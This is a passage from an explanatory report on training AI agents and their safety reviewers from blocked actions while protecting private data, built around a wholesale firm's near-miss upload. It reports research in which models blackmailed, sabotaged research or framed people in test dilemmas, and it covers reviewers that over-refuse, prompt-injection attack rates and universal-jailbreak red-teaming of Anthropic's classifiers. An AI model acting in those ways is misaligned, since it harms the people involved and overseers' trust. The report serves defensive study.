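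Local rules don't have to pass the confidence test, because LiSA uses them to warn the reviewer that similar cases have had conflicting outcomes. This makes them easy to create by mistake. One wrong report and one correct report can form a mixed group, and the reviewer can see the resulting rules the next day. It would also see that there was one report on each side, but not which one was wrong.

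### How well the rules worked

The researchers tested LiSA on three datasets. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ contain cases about whether it is appropriate to share a piece of information in a particular situation, and AgentHarm contains harmful and harmless requests to agents. LiSA handled 50 or 60 cases per simulated day for five or ten days and received a report for every case it got wrong. The researchers then measured its performance on separate cases using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "allow" and "refuse".

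The table gives the averages across the three datasets with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the reviewer. For the last column, the researchers reversed the correct decision in a random 20% of reports.

| Method | What it stores | Macro-F1, correct reports | Macro-F1, 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| AGrail | A checklist | 0.857 | 0.832 |
| Synapse | Corrected cases | 0.891 | 0.863 |
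| ReasoningBank | General rules | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | General rules, local rules and past cases | 0.962 | 0.917 |

When the reports were correct, general rules worked better than stored cases because one rule can cover many situations. But a wrong rule also does more damage than a wrong case, and ReasoningBank fell slightly behind Synapse when the researchers reversed some reports.

LiSA's two additions, local rules and a confidence test, help in different conditions. With correct reports, removing the local rules lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.931, while removing the confidence test hardly changed it. With 20% of reports reversed, removing the confidence test lowered the score from 0.917 to 0.854. The score also depends on how well the rules are written. With correct reports, it was only 0.915 when the small model wrote them.

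Real reports would be harder to learn from. The simulation reported every error, and its false reports were as likely to be about allowed actions as blocked ones. In practice, a user whose harmless upload is blocked will notice immediately, but a harmful upload might go unnoticed for months. Rules that allow actions would therefore gain support faster than rules that refuse them. The firm could set a higher threshold for rules that allow actions. At 0.8, for example, such a rule would need 13 supporting reports with no contradictions. LiSA permits separate thresholds, but the researchers say they haven't shown how well these control the balance between wrongly allowing actions and wrongly blocking them.

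### A rule that names the customer and one that does not

Suppose one of the 2,140 customers in the wholesale firm's table is a shop called Marlow Garden Supplies, and the firm enters the stopped upload as a report. Here are two possible rules:

- Narrow: "Do not post Marlow Garden Supplies' unpaid balance to a public site."
- General: "Do not post records about individual customers to a public site."

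| Later action | Correct decision | Narrow rule | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post the same table to a public site | Refuse | Refuses | Refuses |
| Post another customer's balance to a public site | Refuse | Misses it | Refuses |
| Publish a testimonial that Marlow approved | Allow | Allows | Wrongly refuses |
| Put the table in the managers' private folder | Refuse | Misses it | Misses it |

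Each rule gets two of the four right, but the general rule is much more useful. If an agent posts one customer's balance, the narrow rule protects only one of the 2,140 customers, while the general rule protects them all. The general rule's mistake is also easier to correct, because whoever wanted to publish the testimonial would probably report it. LiSA could then add a local rule for material a customer has approved.

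Anyone who reads the narrow rule learns that Marlow is a customer and owes money, and the reviewer could repeat this when explaining a later block. Someone who reads the general rule learns only that the firm has customer records and, perhaps, that an agent once tried to post some.

The firm can have a rule that is both better and safer because the decision doesn't depend on Marlow's name. If Marlow's contract made its business with the firm confidential, the firm might need a rule against mentioning Marlow, and that rule would have to identify Marlow somehow.

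LiSA's confidence test also happens to favour rules that disclose less, because five reports about customer records in general are much more likely than five about Marlow. This is only a tendency, since a rule can start with five unrelated reports, and local rules skip the test.

As tested, LiSA retains the content it learns from. It keeps every report so that it can rebuild the local rules and show the reviewer similar cases. The local rules can also contain details from the cases, because LiSA uses those details to fill in the template. One pair mentions Ben, Emily and Sarah, fictional people from the test scenarios. The general rules published in *LiSA* contain no names.

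The firm could delete the reports once it had general rules, but the reviewer would probably make more mistakes. The drop from 0.962 to 0.931 without local rules gives a rough idea of how much worse the reviewer would do. The actual drop could be larger, because that version may still have shown the reviewer similar past cases.

Neither rule addresses the agent's mistake of choosing the wrong file. A better rule might be "Do not share a file that differs from the document the user requested." It names nobody and would cover both the public site and the private folder. However, the larger model would have to work out from the report that the agent had confused two files before it could write this rule. The reviewer would also need to know what was in the file to apply it.

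### Feedback that lasts for one task

Other systems, including Claude Code and Codex, send the reason for a block directly to the agent so it can revise its plan. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIAD, a system whose reviewer can answer "proceed", "refuse" or "update". "Update" means the user's task is legitimate but the agent's plan is unsafe. The reviewer then explains the problem, and the agent gets up to three attempts to fix it.

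Sun and colleagues tested TRIAD on harmless tasks into which an attacker had inserted instructions. Compared with no reviewer, it reduced the average attack success rate from 74.45% to 10.42% and raised the share of tasks completed from 28.45% to 68.60%. Training the reviewer to request revisions let the agents finish far more tasks and also nearly doubled the number of successful attacks. Without that training, the same model let only about 5.5% of attacks succeed, but the agents completed just 26% of their tasks, largely because the reviewer refused so often. TRIAD also increased the average time per step from 1.9 to 7 seconds.

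TRIAD's feedback message repeats the proposed action, so the wholesale firm's agent would receive its entire upload command again. However, TRIAD puts the message in a temporary context and adds only the final, approved action to the agent's history. The command and the explanation would disappear after that step, but the customer table that the agent had read would remain.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, instead wrote their rules in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. Their reviewer checked tool calls by five models in simulated customer service for shops, airlines and a phone company. They sorted its 1,613 policy denials by what the agent should have done instead:

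| Fix needed | Denials |
|---|---|
| Use one of the agent's own tools | 534 |
| Complete an earlier step, such as authenticating the customer | 298 |
| Change the values in the call | 252 |
| Nothing: the action was already done | 191 |
| Get the customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing: the policy forbids the action | 153 |

These counts contain no customer data, but a developer can learn much more from them than from the total. A third of the denials occurred because agents called tools they had no permission to use, nearly all of them on the customer's own phone. One clearer instruction might prevent most of these. Similarly, the wholesale firm could add a field to its log that reads "fix needed: different file". To fill it in, someone would have to see the content once, but the firm wouldn't have to keep that content.

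For the 252 calls with wrong values, Sankar and colleagues also had Lean search for a similar call that the policy would allow. It found one for 88 of them, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these repairs were simple, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. The search ran after the tests had ended, so no agent received a repair.

In some of the tests, the agents received written feedback that named the broken rule and gave a hint. Compared with a bare denial, this feedback reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised the share of denied actions that agents later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The effect was modest partly because the agents had no proper way to carry out many of the denied actions.

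Verma, Prasun and Kumar, who work for the company that makes the product, give weaker evidence for plan revision in *RAIL Guard* (2026). They ran four models through 400 scenarios each. The agents carried out unsafe actions in 10.6% of runs with no reviewer, 7.7% when a reviewer checked each action first, and 7.1% when the agent could also revise its plan. The last improvement amounts to about 10 runs in 1,600 and could easily be chance. They also report that no agent switched to a different unsafe tool call in 31 plan revisions. That is encouraging, but with so few revisions the true rate of such switches could still be as high as about 9%.

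### Deleting a record but not what came from it

Unlike temporary feedback, a lasting rule may later need to be removed. Many memory systems for agents keep outdated notes and mark them as revoked. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether agents still act on such notes by giving five memory systems a revoked policy and its replacement. For example, the old policy might let one person approve a software release and the new one forbid it.

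Two systems returned the revoked policy in a form that software could filter out, though one did so only because the researchers had turned off its default filter. Agents using these systems took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). When the researchers filtered out revoked notes, the rate fell to zero.

The filter stopped working reliably once an agent had written down its own decision. In a test with simulated tools, a first agent followed the revoked policy and used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs, then recorded its decision. A second agent, given an ordinary question, repeated the dangerous action in 42 of those 62 runs without the filter and in 13 with it. The 13 are better evidence of harm from the first agent's note, because without the filter the revoked policy could have misled the second agent directly. Some of the 13 may have had other causes, since 8 of 360 first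 agents used a dangerous tool even with the filter on.

How the agent saves an unsafe decision greatly affects how often the next agent acts unsafely. In a related test, Shen and colleagues stored the decision directly as a new record, and the next agent acted unsafely in 71.6% of runs despite the filter. The rate was 7.5% when the decision went through the memory system's normal processing, which discarded most such notes.

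Shen and colleagues studied notes that a system had marked as revoked rather than deleted. But deleting the old policy would leave the same gap, because the agent's note is a separate record. LiSA's rules are also derived records, so they would remain after the firm deleted the reports behind them unless it deleted the rules too.

Which rules the firm should remove depends on why it is deleting the report. If Marlow is a sole trader who asks the firm to erase their personal data, the firm has to delete the narrow rule but could keep the general one, which contains nothing about Marlow. If the report turns out to be wrong, the firm needs to reconsider both rules.

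LiSA stores the identifiers of the reports behind each general rule, so the firm could find the rules that list the deleted report. But a new rule lists every report from its day, including unrelated ones, so the firm couldn't tell which of those rules had depended on the deleted one. Subtracting it from the count could also disable a good rule, because going from five supporting reports to four lowers the confidence from 0.607 to 0.549, just below the threshold. To correct the rules properly, the firm would have to rewrite them from that day's remaining reports. If it had already deleted those for privacy, it could only keep each rule as it was or discard it.

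## Training on invented cases and stated reasons

Instead of writing rules from its reports, a firm can invent new cases that contain the same mistake as a withheld action, train on those, and delete the original. The new cases can improve the agent as well as the reviewer, and the firm can keep them indefinitely because the people in them don't exist. Anthropic and OpenAI already test their coding reviewers on invented actions.

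### From one stopped upload to a training set

The wholesale firm would start by describing the error. It could use its structured fields to write "The agent tried to post customer records to a public site." Somebody who read the full transcript could write a better description: "The agent opened a file with a plausible name, didn't notice that it wasn't what the user had asked for, and chose a public link because it was quick." Only the second description includes the confusion about the file, so somebody has to read the transcript before the firm deletes it.

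Next, a model invents new names, data and settings. It might move the story to a school, where a secretary asks an agent to send the autumn timetable to the parents' committee. The agent opens autumn_pupils.csv, a list of children's allergies, and mistakes it for the timetable. The model then writes harmful and harmless versions that differ in only a few details:

| User's request | File the agent is about to share | Destination | Correct decision |
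|---|---|---|---|
| Send the committee the timetable | Allergy list | Public website | Withhold |
| Send the committee the timetable | Allergy list | Committee's private folder | Withhold |
| Put the timetable on the school website | Timetable | Public website | Allow |
| Send the cook the allergy list | Allergy list | Kitchen's private folder | Allow |
| Put the allergy list on the school website | Allergy list | Public website | Withhold |

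If the firm used only the first and fourth rows, a reviewer could get both right by blocking everything public. The second and third rows make that rule fail. The last row keeps the reviewer from approving every file that matches the request.

The firm then has to check that each label is right and that nothing from the original remains. It could search the new cases for the 2,140 customers' names and the password, but only before it deletes the table. If the model had replaced "Heron-2026" with "Otter-2026", the search would find nothing, but the new password would still reveal the original's pattern of an animal and a year. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

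Finally, the reviewer trains on the cases and their labels. To train the agent, the firm would add a better action to each case, such as comparing the file with the request before sharing it. It might also add the reason for the action. The firm can then delete the transcript. The description of the error is a derived record, but it mentions no customer.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started one of their datasets from an even shorter description, which said that the model was willing to take extreme action to advance its interests. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, turned this into a list of relevant principles, then types of prompt, then scenarios, then full prompts and responses. It also reviewed and rewrote its own work, partly to remove unrealistic habits such as users introducing themselves by name.

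### A filter trained on written rules

Anthropic has trained filters for dangerous chemistry in a similar way, starting from written rules instead of incidents. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair of models that check what users send to Claude and what Claude writes back. The rules list harmful topics, such as producing restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as wastewater treatment. The paper calls this list a constitution, but it is separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave.

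A model without the usual safety training wrote questions on these topics, with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers filtered out accidental refusals, then translated and paraphrased the examples to produce more. They also added ordinary harmless text from contractors, not customers.

The invented harmless examples improved the filter's robustness by more than 40%, even though its training data already included the pool of ordinary text. Harmless examples help the filter catch harmful messages because the researchers set its threshold according to how many harmless messages it blocks. If the filter recognises harmless messages more reliably, it can use a stricter threshold without blocking more of them.

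In preliminary experiments, the researchers also looked for harmless topics that an earlier filter had blocked too often, added them to the list and retrained. They give no figures, but the method needs only a category from each mistaken block. If the filter kept blocking questions from a water company's engineers, adding "wastewater treatment" to the list might fix the problem without anyone storing the questions.

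Invented examples can still contain hazardous content. The training set for this filter contains answers to dangerous questions, so the developer has to guard it as carefully as a real transcript.

Anthropic measured protection by paying people to look for a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past the safeguards on most dangerous questions in a field. The table includes a successor described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

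| Version | Traffic refused | Computing cost | Measured protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | About 44% | Higher than the improved version's | No universal jailbreak in roughly 4,700 hours of testing |
| 2025 improved version | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter | 23.7% on top of running Claude | Over 95% of automated attack attempts refused, against 14% without the filter |
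| 2026 version | 0.05% | 3.5% of the earlier design's | No universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours of testing |

The 2025 paper's two best results come from different filters. Human testers tested a prototype that was too strict for real use. The researchers used automated attacks to test the other filter, which added few extra refusals and covered only chemical weapons. When they applied the improved method to the prototype's rules, the resulting filter refused about 1.74% of traffic.

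The improved filter was least reliable near the boundary between harmful and harmless chemistry. It wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a difficult science test, but 1.5% of those in the easier MMLU. Larger filters made fewer of these mistakes, so the mistakes may come partly from a lack of chemistry knowledge and not only from the training examples. The researchers also tried "benign" examples from an automated attack generator but left them out because many were so close to the harmful topics that they made the labels less reliable.

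The 2026 version still trains on synthetic data. It saves compute by running a lightweight first check on Claude's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it writes, so that a more compute-intensive model examines only about 5.5% of traffic. The new design explains less of the drop in refusals than it seems to, since Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the earlier design and 1 in 198,000 attempts on the new one. At the earlier rate they would have found about 4, so luck could explain part of the improvement.

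Both teams needed real conversations to measure false positives. Sharma and colleagues used 5,000 random conversations with Claude, and Cunningham and colleagues ran their filter on live traffic for a month without letting it block anything. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve the filter.

### Synthetic text with a formal guarantee

A developer could instead train a model on the real records and have it write similar ones. The new records would resemble the originals more closely, but the model may also copy private details. *SynthTextEval* (2025) tested this approach on court cases and medical records and found that text generated without differential privacy was more useful but leaked more personal data from the originals.

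Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the generator, and therefore the text it produces. A number called ε sets this limit, and smaller values give stronger privacy. The limit applies to one record at a time, so a password that appears in 40 records is less protected than one that appears in a single record.

The loss of quality can be severe. For *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) created about 200,000 records describing fictional creatures, so no model could know the facts in advance. They trained one copy of a base model on the records, trained a second copy on text the first generated, and asked the second copy questions about the creatures.

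| What the model trained on | Correct on facts in about 200 records | Correct on facts in one record |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Original records | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| Synthetic text, no privacy limit | 92.5% | 2.1% |
| Synthetic text, ε = 100 | 13.7% | 0.8% |
| Synthetic text, ε = 10 | 3.86% | 0.8% |

At ε = 10, the private text lost nearly all the facts but still looked much like the original. A standard similarity score fell only from 0.83 to 0.73. Liu and colleagues suspect that private training suppresses names and numbers because it limits the influence of unusual examples. In a second test, on news articles, private text started to help only once a fact appeared in about 600 articles.

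A reviewer may not need to remember facts, however. In *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, Çano and Habernal (2025) tested private synthetic text as training data for classifiers. At ε = 1, the texts were 1.77 to 5.94 times shorter than those generated without a privacy limit, and also less grammatical and less varied. A classifier trained on private versions of interviews about deaths still identified the cause with 84% to 87% accuracy, compared with 89% for one trained on the real interviews. But when the task was to sort books into 227 genres, accuracy fell from 31–40% without a privacy limit to about 10%. Private text might therefore teach a reviewer a broad distinction it sees often, but probably not a fine one.

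Newer methods of generating synthetic text may lose less relative to real text. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) reports results close to those from real text on its own test. Liu and colleagues argue that many such tests reward a model for matching the style of the data or for knowledge it already had, so the method would be more convincing if it also did well on theirs.

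None of this helps much with the wholesale firm's upload, which may be the only one of its kind. Differential privacy is supposed to hide whatever appears in a single record. The method in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and avoids writing anything similar to a rare text. It works on texts that stay on users' own devices, so many firms could perhaps use something like it to pool their common errors, but it would leave out the unusual ones. Unusual errors are also the most dangerous to include without protection, since *Position* (2026) argues that people with rare combinations of attributes are the hardest to model accurately and the easiest to re-identify. For a single event, a written description of the error is a better starting point.

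### Training on the action or the reason

Kutasov and colleagues tested how far the lessons from invented cases spread. Their main tests placed a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. The researchers then trained it further on different sets of invented conversations:

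| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, in which the AI also reasons well about ethics | 30 million | About 3% |
| More cases of that kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

To get better reasoning, the researchers instructed the model to think carefully about rules, honesty and human oversight while it wrote its responses, then removed the instruction before training. The model avoided the wrong action in both sets of 30 million tokens, so the difference between 15% and 3% comes mainly from how it explained itself. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 conversations.

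In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only answers questions. In one example, a security specialist at a power company asks how much the company should let automated defences do without human approval. Claude discusses the risks, suggests ways to speed up approvals and leaves the decision to the people responsible. The dataset looks very little like the test, in which the AI acts on its own with tools, but training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test.

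As a last step, Claude rewrote each piece of advice with the relevant part of its constitution in view. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewriting could change the advice as well as the reasons given for it, so this comparison doesn't show how much the reasons contributed.

The researchers also ran a separate automated audit covering a wider range of situations. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour there, while the advice dataset produced the best overall result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. After Anthropic trained it on cases like the test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The training had therefore made the test less useful as a warning of misbehaviour elsewhere.

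The wholesale firm could make the same mistake by training its agent on invented schools and then testing it on more invented schools. A perfect score would be weak evidence that the agent wouldn't attach the wrong contract to an email. The firm would need separately written tests with different settings and tools.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on invented articles about Claude's constitution and on fiction about AIs that behave well. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers don't know which features of the stories matter.

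Other evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about well-behaved or misbehaving AIs. Documents about misbehaving AIs made the model behave worse in similar situations, but this effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. The choice of documents made little difference on more realistic tests. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

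Lindsey's statement is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, since Kutasov's team highlights its most successful methods and one of its datasets generalised poorly. OpenAI's result conflicts more directly with theirs on whether the effect of training on documents lasts through later training, though the two teams used different documents and models. A developer can't assume that a model will generalise a lesson just because the lesson includes a reason.

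An agent probably learns most from the reason for a block when its near miss came from a bad choice. The wholesale firm's agent chose a public link because it was quick. If it learned why customers' debts should stay private, it might also avoid other careless ways of sharing them. But the agent also mistook the customer table for a sales summary. Bad values didn't cause that mistake, and an explanation of privacy might not make the agent read files more carefully. It may need practice at checking files in many settings. Kutasov and colleagues measured deliberate wrongdoing, so their results provide little evidence about honest mistakes.

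### What invented cases leave out

Invented cases tend to omit details that nobody thought to describe. In the firm's table, the password was in a notes column beside a remark about last year's password. A model asked to invent "a file with a password in it" would probably put it in a column called "password". A reviewer trained on many such files might learn to check the column names and ignore the notes.

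The context around an invented case can also be too tidy. Kutasov and colleagues had to tell Claude that real users write short, disorganised messages and leave out background. They also found that the model improved faster on the misbehaviour tests when they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some ordinary training conversations, even though the tools were useless for the task. A model may therefore learn less than expected from an invented upload that lacks the usual clutter of a real session.

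Invented cases also don't show how often an error happens. Suppose half the firm's training cases are harmful, and the trained reviewer gives a new action a 90% chance of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 10 in 10,000 real actions are harmful, as in the earlier example, the firm has to adjust those odds:

real odds = reviewer's odds × (harmful share ÷ harmless share in real use) ÷ (harmful share ÷ harmless share in training)

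This gives 9 × (0.001 ÷ 0.999) ÷ 1, or about 0.009, so the real chance of harm is about 0.9%. If the firm blocked everything that scored 90%, nearly all its blocks would be false positives. Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by using collections of ordinary conversations to set their thresholds.

To make the adjustment, the firm needs only the number of actions its agents proposed and the number that were truly harmful. Neither count contains sensitive content, but to get the second, somebody has to judge a sample of the denied and approved actions before their content is deleted.

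## What a model remembers from rejected examples

If the wholesale firm trains its agent on the stopped upload itself instead of on invented cases, deleting the transcript afterward doesn't change the agent's weights, which are a derived record of the upload. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that models with public weights readily reproduce data from the last stages of their training, which is when a developer would train on near misses like this one.

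Training data can leak from a model in two ways. If someone types the start of the upload command, the model might complete it. Or someone who already has a text might be able to tell from the probability the model assigns it that the developer trained on it. The second kind of leak only confirms a guess, but that still matters for a text as easy to guess as "Heron-2026".

### Four ways to train on a withheld action

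Let x be everything the agent read before it acted, y⁻ the withheld action, and y⁺ a safe alternative. In the firm's case, x includes the customer table, y⁻ is the upload command with the table inside it, and y⁺ is the command that put the summary in the private folder. The probability a model assigns to a text y, written π(y), is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token given x and the tokens before it.

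| Method | What training minimises | Does it need the withheld text? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the safe alternative | −log π(y⁺) | No |
| Lower the probability of the withheld action | log π(y⁻) | Yes, all of it |
| Give the agent's own attempt y a reward r | −r log π(y) | Only for the update that uses that attempt |
| Train on the pair | The DPO loss, below | Yes, all of it, until training ends |

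Imitation keeps the upload command out of training, but the agent never learns that the upload was a mistake. The customer table is also still in x. Trainers usually compute the loss only on the agent's action, so the agent reads the table but isn't trained to reproduce it.

Lowering the probability of the upload trains the agent to avoid it. But log π(y⁻) has no minimum, so training can keep pushing it down long after the agent has stopped proposing such uploads. This may damage the agent's ability to do legitimate ones.

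With a reward of −1, the third formula is the same as the second. In practice, though, the third has the agent write a new attempt, which a checker scores, and the software can discard the text right after the update. To learn from an old near miss this way, the firm could train a separate reward model on it and use that model to score the agent's new attempts, so the agent would receive only a number. But the firm would also have to guard or delete the reward model, because it would have been trained on the withheld text.

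### Why preference training needs the whole rejected text

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses without a reward model. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, give the loss for one pair, which in this section's notation is

L = −log σ(βΔ), where Δ = log [π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)] − log [π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)]

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, often 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the safe action's log-probability by 2 and lowers the upload's by 10, Δ is 12 and, with β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.26.

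*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) writes out the gradient, which tells the software how to adjust the weights:

∇L = −β (1 − σ(βΔ)) [∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)]

The last term depends on every token of the upload command, including all 2,140 rows. It also depends on the current weights, so the software must recompute it each time it uses the pair. The firm could calculate the frozen model's probabilities in advance, but it couldn't replace the command with a hash or a category. Once training ends, the agent runs on its weights alone, so the firm can delete the pair.

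The firm might not need the real rows, though. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred response and much less on the rejected one, so invented customers in the rejected command might work nearly as well. The firm could also exclude the rows from the loss. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes pairs of answers with identical reasoning but different formatting, where the loss counted only the formatting so that training didn't penalise good reasoning. The firm could similarly count only the destination of the upload. The agent would still read the rows during training, but it wouldn't learn to make them more or less likely. Neither paper tested whether either change reduces memorisation.

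DPO can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to privacy. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probability changes, so it would also fall to 0.26 if the safe action's log-probability dropped by 5 and the upload's by 17. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that training can shift probability from preferred responses to ones with the opposite meaning, especially when the two responses in a pair are similar. Two commands that contain the same table and differ only in destination could easily cause this. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to the rejected response's dominant influence on the loss and proposes a version that limits it. *MemReader* (2026) reports a similar problem in using DPO to train a model that manages an agent's memory. The scores of preferred and rejected samples both kept falling, and the team switched to a numerical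 reward.

### An experiment with invented file paths

*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) reports the central early experiment on memorisation in this kind of training. It examines whether a code-completion model reproduces its training examples, and whether training it through a reward model prevents this.

The researchers had a model write 6,554 short Python programs that used a fictitious cryptography library, so that no other model could have seen them before. In 3,562 of the programs, they picked a random line as the text to complete and labelled it good. The other 2,992 programs opened a file. In about half of these, they replaced the file's path with one of 100 invented paths that contained a person's name, such as one in a "MedicalRecords" folder, and labelled it good. In the other half, they left the original path and labelled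 it bad.

The memorisation test gave the trained model the code around the missing text. An example counted as memorised if the model's completion differed from the original by no more than about 10% of its characters and a control model that hadn't trained on these programs didn't come that close. The test excluded very short texts and ones the model could copy from the surrounding code.

The main model was Gemini Nano-1, which has 1.8 billion parameters. The direct preference training used two Gemma models and IPO, a method closely related to DPO.

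| Training method | Ordinary lines memorised | Invented paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct imitation, Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning, Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

For ordinary lines, the reward model made a very large difference. A number carries little information about the text behind it, and the reinforcement learning step used only the surrounding code and discarded the original completions. The models also memorised the surrounding code in fewer than 0.5% of examples after 70 passes through the data. Results were similar with larger models and with ordinary language.

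IPO did almost as well as the reward model on the invented paths, which are more like the firm's password. The comparison also uses different base models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Most importantly for near misses, Pappu and colleagues measured memorisation only of examples labelled good. A withheld upload would be labelled bad, and training would lower its probability.

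### Can someone detect a rejected text?

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, tested both preferred and rejected responses. Their attacker has a text and tries to tell whether the model trained on it by comparing the text's probability before and after training. Training should make a preferred response unusually likely and a rejected one unusually unlikely. They report AUROC, the chance that the test ranks a random training example above a random text that wasn't in the training data, which is 0.5 for guessing.

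For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on answers from a programming forum, the AUROC for rejected responses was 0.76 with DPO but only 0.52 with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model. For the whole pair, it was 0.93 with DPO and 0.52 with PPO. On film reviews, an easier task, the AUROC for rejected responses with DPO was only about 0.6.

Training on the rejected upload would therefore let an outsider test guesses at the password, much like an unsalted hash. The test is far less certain than checking a hash, and the attacker needs the model's probabilities from before and after training. Most commercial services don't reveal these probabilities, but an employee with access to the weights could get them.

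*Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (Yang, Liu and Li, 2026) comes closest to the firm's case. The researchers invented 100 private identifiers and built pairs in which the rejected response revealed one and the preferred response didn't. They added these pairs to ordinary preference data and trained two small models with DPO. In the larger model, the average log-probability per token of the hidden part of an identifier was −7.3 without the new pairs and between −11.8 and −31.9 with them. Even the smallest change made each token, on average, about 80 times less likely than in a model trained without the identifiers.

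This suggests that a model is unlikely to output a secret that appears only in rejected text, although Yang and colleagues didn't try to extract the identifiers. Membership was still partly detectable, with an AUROC of about 0.6 across all kinds of pairs, compared with 0.8 for training without the privacy pairs. The reduction varied between kinds of pairs, and each model trained for only 100 steps.

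### What a numerical reward leaves behind

Newer results make reward-based training look less private than it did in 2024. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines training in which a program scores each answer, for example by checking a mathematical result. The paper's test for whether a prompt was used in training compares how the model behaves on that prompt before and after training. The test achieved an AUROC of about 0.8, or about 0.7 for instruction following and tool use, and works best when training changed the model's behaviour on the prompt.

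This doesn't contradict the figure of 0.52 for PPO, because Feng's team looked for responses and Liu's team looked for prompts. But the wholesale firm's prompt is also sensitive, because it includes the customer table.

A reward can also accidentally reinforce the withheld action. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models on factual questions and rewarded each attempt according to its final answer, so a model could write something false while reasoning, correct itself and still earn the reward. They turned these false statements into multiple-choice questions and tracked how often the models chose the false answers as training went on.

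Recall of false statements from rewarded attempts rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 for statements from questions outside the training set. The increase was almost the same whether or not the model had retracted the statement. It lasted through a second pass over the data, and a standard penalty for drifting from the original model reduced it by only about half a percentage point. The increase was largest on hard questions, probably because the method gives more weight to a correct attempt when few others succeed.

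The firm's agent also corrected itself after the denial. If the firm rewarded the whole session for its good ending, the reward would also make the upload command more likely. To avoid this, the firm could exclude the command from the rewarded text or penalize it separately. The experiment involved false facts, so the size of the effect might differ for passwords and customer data.

Low measured rates of copying may also understate how much a model remembers. *Extracting alignment data in open models* compared texts by meaning as well as wording and concluded that approximate string matching would have missed at least nine tenths of the data it could extract. Pappu's team used string matching to get the 0.9% rate they found after reward training, so that figure may leave out examples that the model reproduced in other words. A paraphrase can still reveal private information such as a customer's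 debts, although for a password the exact string matters.

### Clipping each example and adding noise

A developer can limit what any one example leaves in the weights by training with differential privacy. For each example, the software computes a gradient g, a list with one number for every trainable parameter. It shrinks any gradient that is longer than a chosen bound C, adds up the results, adds random noise, and divides by the number of examples, n:

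clipped g = g × min(1, C / length of g)

update = (sum of clipped gradients + noise) / n

Clipping means that no example can move the sum by more than C, and the noise hides movements of that size. The noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of mC, where m is the noise multiplier. Across p parameters, its total length is about mC√p, so in the average update it is

noise length ≈ mC√p / n

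With a million trainable parameters and a noise multiplier of 1, √p is 1,000:

| Examples in the update | Length of the noise | Largest possible signal |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 1,000C / 52 ≈ 19C | C |
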